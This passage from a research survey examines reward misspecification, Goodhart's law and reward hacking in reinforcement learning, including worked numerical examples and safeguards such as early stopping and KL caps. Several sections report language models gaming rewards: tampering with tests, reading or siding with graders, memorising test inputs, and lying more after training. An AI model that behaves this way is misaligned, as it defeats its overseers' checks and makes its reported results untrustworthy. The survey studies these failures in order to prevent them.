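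The model's judgements were often wrong. On a button-pressing task for a robot arm, only 59% were correct, yet SAC learned faster with them than with a dense reward written by a human. Using the same kind of judgement directly as an extra reward interfered with learning on three of five tasks, because the agent pursued rewards based on the model's mistakes.

In a further test, on a door-opening task, the researchers replaced the model with a program whose error rate they could set. Even when every judgement was wrong, so that the shaping pushed the arm away from its goal, SAC learned the task on average over 20 runs. Wrong guidance slowed early learning but didn't change what the agent was learning to do. Potentials of this kind help less when the judgements are less accurate, and with judgements no better than chance, they improved only slightly on the true reward.

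### Sparse or guiding rewards?

The true reward is hard to beat when the learner can already earn it fairly often. In LavaGap and FourRooms, PPO did best with no added guidance. In Hungry Thirsty, the true objective was the best of the 107 reward functions for both PPO and A2C, although experts had written the others to help. In such tasks, added guidance helps little and risks creating a loophole.

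When success is very rare, the true reward gives the learner almost nothing to learn from. In a study by Chang and colleagues, learners on a simulated robotic hand task scored 0.06 with the sparse reward and 11.4 with the human-written one. A reward that adds guidance isn't always enough either. In a puzzle where the agent must cross six rooms, none of the rewards that Wang and colleagues tried raised the success rate above 1%.

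A designer can tell which situation applies by first training on the true reward and counting successes. If successes are too rare, the designer can make them more common without changing the reward by starting some episodes closer to the goal, as the hints in the POPE experiments did. Potential-based shaping is the next safest. Free-form bonuses can do more, as they did for the bird that couldn't see its food, but the designer then has to check for loops and score every trained policy on the true objective.

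Some methods shrink the bonus to zero during training, so that the agent finishes training on the true reward alone. This removes the incentive to circle, but it doesn't teach the agent where the goal is. An agent that has only circled receives no reward once the bonus is gone, and must again find the goal by chance.

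## Does a better optimiser make a flawed reward more dangerous?

Designers often train on a proxy reward, which only partly matches what they want. A policy that falls short of the maximum proxy reward may serve them better than one that reaches it, because the one that reaches it may do so by exploiting the mismatch.

### How a flaw can stay hidden

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. The proxy is 60% of an answer's true value plus 40% of an irrelevant score.

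| Answer | Starting probability | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Of the three policies that always give the same answer, the one that gives C scores highest on the proxy but is the worst for the designer. The proxy looks sound at first because it scores A higher than B and because C hardly ever appears.

Suppose plain policy gradient trains a softmax policy on this proxy, with exact gradients and a learning rate of 1. C, the answer with the highest reward, becomes rarer at first, as in the three-action example from the section on exploration. Its probability falls to about 0.18% after some 8,000 updates, while the policy's average true value rises from 0.74 to 0.90. A developer who stops there will conclude that the reward works. If training continues, C's probability reaches 50% after about 31,000 updates,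 and the average true value falls towards 0.4.

A better optimiser finds C sooner. The resetting method of Huang and colleagues makes the highest-reward answer more likely in every round. With η = 1 and every round solved exactly, it gives the following:

| Rounds | Chance of C | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
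| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 94% | 0.639 | 0.43 |

Between rounds 30 and 300 the proxy gains only 0.02, and the true value halves.

Language models trained against a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks, can show the same pattern. In a medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy score and a separate "gold" score of quality rose together until about step 240. The gold score peaked there at 31.2% and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

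A model does not always learn to exploit a flaw in its reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against graders with known biases, such as favouring answers that praise themselves. In two of the settings, the models did not exploit the bias. The paper's hypothesis is that the favoured behaviour was too rare for the model to discover in the time available.

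A few examples of cheating can make a model more likely to exploit a flawed reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), most off-the-shelf models did not learn to cheat, although the training reward allowed it. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked solutions, of which 1.2%, fewer than 200, contained cheating. After that, reinforcement learning led most of them to exploit the reward. Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated even after this training, so the rarity of cheating is not the only factor.

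### Sudden drops in true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic study of how an agent's capability affects its exploitation of a flawed reward. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments. PPO controlled cars in traffic and set social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, SAC gave insulin to a diabetic patient, and a third algorithm played the Atari game Riverraid. The main experiments varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Others varied the length of training, the precision of the actions or the accuracy of the observations.

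In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden. The clearest example is a motorway junction where the designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge, which slows the traffic a little. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway could drive faster, but the passengers on the slip road never arrived.

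The COVID proxy left out the political consequences of restrictions. The larger policy imposed restrictions early, before the public could see many infections. It kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the early measures would have been unpopular. With the insulin proxy, larger networks reduced the medical risk but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall. The true reward was based on cost, and a patient who could afford the insulin might prefer the larger network.

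The other four proxies did not cause this harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they also scored more points in the ordinary game.

The drops were hard to predict. In most cases the proxy and true rewards stayed positively correlated, even for fully trained policies. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one, but every detector performed about as well as guessing, or worse, on at least one task. They had chosen the proxies by hand, so five out of nine is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewards fail in this way.

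### A geometric account of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it with geometry. The paper represents a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Multiplying each count by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's expected return. With finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise.

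Every reward function is then a direction, and its optimal policy is the point of the solid furthest in that direction. The angle between two directions, ignoring differences that no policy can affect, measures how much the two rewards disagree. The angle is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies identically, so a proxy is rank-correct when its angle to the true reward is zero.

Suppose a policy can do up to 1 unit of useful work, x, and take up to 2 units of shortcuts, y. The true reward is x − 0.5y and the proxy is x + 0.3y, so their directions are 43° apart. A learner that starts at zero and follows the proxy's steepest slope adds 0.3 units of shortcuts for each unit of work. When work reaches its limit of 1, the true reward has risen to 0.85. The learner can then increase the proxy only by taking more shortcuts, so it moves along the boundary x = 1 until y = 2. The proxy rises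 from 1.09 to 1.6, and the true reward falls to 0.

The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below

sin(θ) × (length of the proxy's vector)

Below this value, at least one reward within the angle θ would fall if training continued. In the example the proxy's length is 1.04, so with θ = 43° the threshold is about 0.72. The first stretch gains 1.04 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so training continues. The slide along the face gains only 0.3, so the rule stops training with a true reward of 0.85. A designer who wrongly believed the angle to be at most 10° would use a threshold of 0.18, so training would continue along the face and lose all the true reward.

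The researchers tested this on small random problems, using value iteration with a randomness setting that they gradually reduced. One version used the same kind of entropy bonus as SAC, so SAC's temperature can also control how hard the learner optimises. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. Early stopping prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule stops as soon as any true reward it allows for could fall.

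The rule also requires knowledge that designers rarely have. They must know how wrong the proxy could be, which usually requires a way to judge the true reward, such as expert opinion. They must also estimate the occupancy measure, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results in large problems.

The damage from further optimisation depends on the proxy's extreme errors as well as its typical ones. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result in which selecting for ever higher proxy scores first becomes useless and then harmful if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values. The top scores are then mostly due to error.

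### An accurate reward model can still fail

Developers often train a network, called a reward model, to predict human judgements, and then use its predictions as the reward. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas Fluri and colleagues show that a low average error on the training data does not guarantee a good policy. They call this problem error-regret mismatch. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

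Suppose good answers are worth 1 and harmful ones 0, and one style of harmful answer makes up 0.01% of the data. A reward model that scores this style 2 and everything else correctly has an average error of only 0.0002. But the policy that maximises this learned reward always gives the harmful answer, so it has the greatest possible regret. The researchers give the example of a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests, except in answers where a cat emoji replaces every space.

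They prove that if the data cover every state and action, a small enough error does guarantee low regret. But the permitted error shrinks with the probability of the rarest state-action pair, which is tiny in any large problem. For a fixed error, the guarantee fails whenever some bad policy mostly visits states and actions that the data barely cover. If there are enough bad policies that each visit a different part of the problem, no dataset can cover them all well. Penalising departures from a reference policy doesn't restore the guarantee in general.

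This is a worst-case result, and Fluri and colleagues leave open how often training produces such a reward model. But it suggests why a weak learner is a poor test of a reward model. The training data often come from the starting policy, and the model's scores are then least reliable for behaviour that this policy rarely produces. A weak learner rarely produces that behaviour either.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a proxy based only on outcomes. They define a catastrophe as doing worse than a threshold set between the result of acting with no knowledge and the much worse result of perfectly maximising an arbitrary reward. For example, a robot with random weights just falls over, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal might make drastic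 changes to the world.

Their theorem says that to avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V₀)

bits of information about the true reward. Here V† is the safety threshold, V₀ is slightly above the value of maximising an arbitrary reward, and the KL divergence compares two coins with those chances of heads. The number p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest.

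The result depends heavily on these numbers. With V† = 0.5, V₀ = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical photo file. Marklund and colleagues arrive at prohibitive amounts of information by suggesting that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that a proxy may need millions or billions of such outcomes. The basic theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version relaxes this assumption for groups of similar outcomes, but real reward models generalise in more complicated ways.

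The same paper has a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy combined with some limit on optimisation does better than acting without knowledge. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that proxy or limit.

### Does more reinforcement learning mean more exploitation?

Recent studies of language models mostly find more exploitation after reinforcement learning. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tasks in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, a file that should contain an article is empty, and the checking program accepts an invented summary. They compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model exploited the tasks more,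 with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others.

Part of this increase may come from greater competence, since some earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or had taught a style of reasoning that leads to them. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect, and for every model it reduced exploitation on at least one task.

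*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models longer tasks with tools that let them skip steps, read the grader's files or tamper with the tests. DeepSeek-V3 exploited 0.6% of the tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from the same base model mainly with reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9%. The rest of their training after the base model also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

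Snapshots from a single run make a better comparison. Højmark and colleagues found that the model sided with its grader more as training went on in the o3 run they studied. In their separate tests for this behaviour, two o3 snapshots took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts.

The choice of training tasks seems to matter more than the amount of training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained two versions of a model on ordinary coding tasks and, separately, on tasks with exploitable tests. It then measured cheating on problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one such benchmark, the two versions cheated 0.5% and 6.4% of the time after ordinary training, and 52% and 13% of the time after training on the exploitable tasks. On another, they cheated less after ordinary training than before it. However, ordinary training also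 made both versions lie more often on a test of honesty, by about 5 to 7 percentage points.

### Are more capable models worse?

Greater capability does not always lead to more exploitation. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate in Thaman's benchmark, at 88.5%, and exploited none of the standard tasks.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes to answer questions about images, using a reward that favoured refusing. A much larger model, used as a judge, classed 42.6% of answers from the smallest model (2 billion parameters) as exploiting the reward, compared with 18.3% from the largest (32 billion). Even so, the largest model's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons.

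Stronger models also did better in *SpecBench*. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write 30 programs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, and stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But the gap also includes failures by genuine programs whose parts don't work together, so some of the stronger models' advantage is better programming.

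Not every study finds an improvement with size. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak grader. A panel of reference graders rated the larger models higher, but the share of newly earned credit that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate for all three.

These results can be reconciled if greater capability makes both the intended solution and the exploit easier to find. The outcome then depends on which of the two becomes easier more quickly. Thaman's harder tasks support this explanation. They had the same loopholes, but an honest solution took about 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models exploited the loopholes more often. Claude Opus 4.5's exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.2%, too small a change to be conclusive for one model.

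Model size and optimiser quality are also separate factors. Yao and colleagues compared three training algorithms using an extreme reward, which gave 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. With the smallest model, GRPO was the slowest to reach a high reward and exploited it least. DAPO's exploitation rate was 67.2% at that size but 45.5% at 8 billion parameters, where it was the lowest of the three. Slower learning therefore protected the small model, but the safest algorithm changed with model size.

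### Imperfect optimisation as a safeguard

A deliberate limit on optimisation can help. In the example with answers A, B and C, always giving A has a KL divergence of 0.7 from the starting policy, and always giving C has one of 3.9. If the designer caps the divergence at 0.6 and the learner finds the best policy for the proxy within that cap, the true value rises from 0.74 to 0.86. The cap works because the exploit is further from the starting policy than the improvement is. But a cap of 2 would lower the true value to 0.59, so the designer has to measure the true value at several caps to choose well.

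The accidental limits of PPO and SAC are much less dependable at keeping a policy near known behaviour. Clipping doesn't bound how far PPO's policy moves, and a failed run can end in strange behaviour, such as a robot shuffling along on its back.

The limits on what learners can find also change. Normalisation, network resets, better hints and longer training are all meant to help learners find what they used to miss, and they work for exploits as well as for intended solutions. The rare switch that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues studied was a behaviour they wanted, but a rare exploit that earned reward would look just as unlearnable until the training budget grew.

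A reward tuned on a weak learner has been tested only on the policies that learner could reach. As with rewards overfitted to one algorithm, good results don't carry over to a new learner, so the designer has to score the new policies on the true objective again. A smooth trend across smaller networks can't replace this check, because Pan and colleagues found sudden drops in performance on the true objective.

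The flaw is easier to find before training. In the example, 200 samples from the starting policy have a 98% chance of including C, which the proxy ranks first, so a person who reads the highest-scoring answers will probably notice the problem. After 8,000 updates of plain policy gradient, the same check would find C only about 30% of the time, because training has made C rarer even though the proxy still ranks it first.

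The designer can then repair the proxy. When Thaman restricted access to the grader's files and checked each step more strictly, the average exploitation rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate stayed at about 83%. Such repairs don't depend on the learner staying weak, but they close only the loopholes someone has thought of, and a stronger model may find others.
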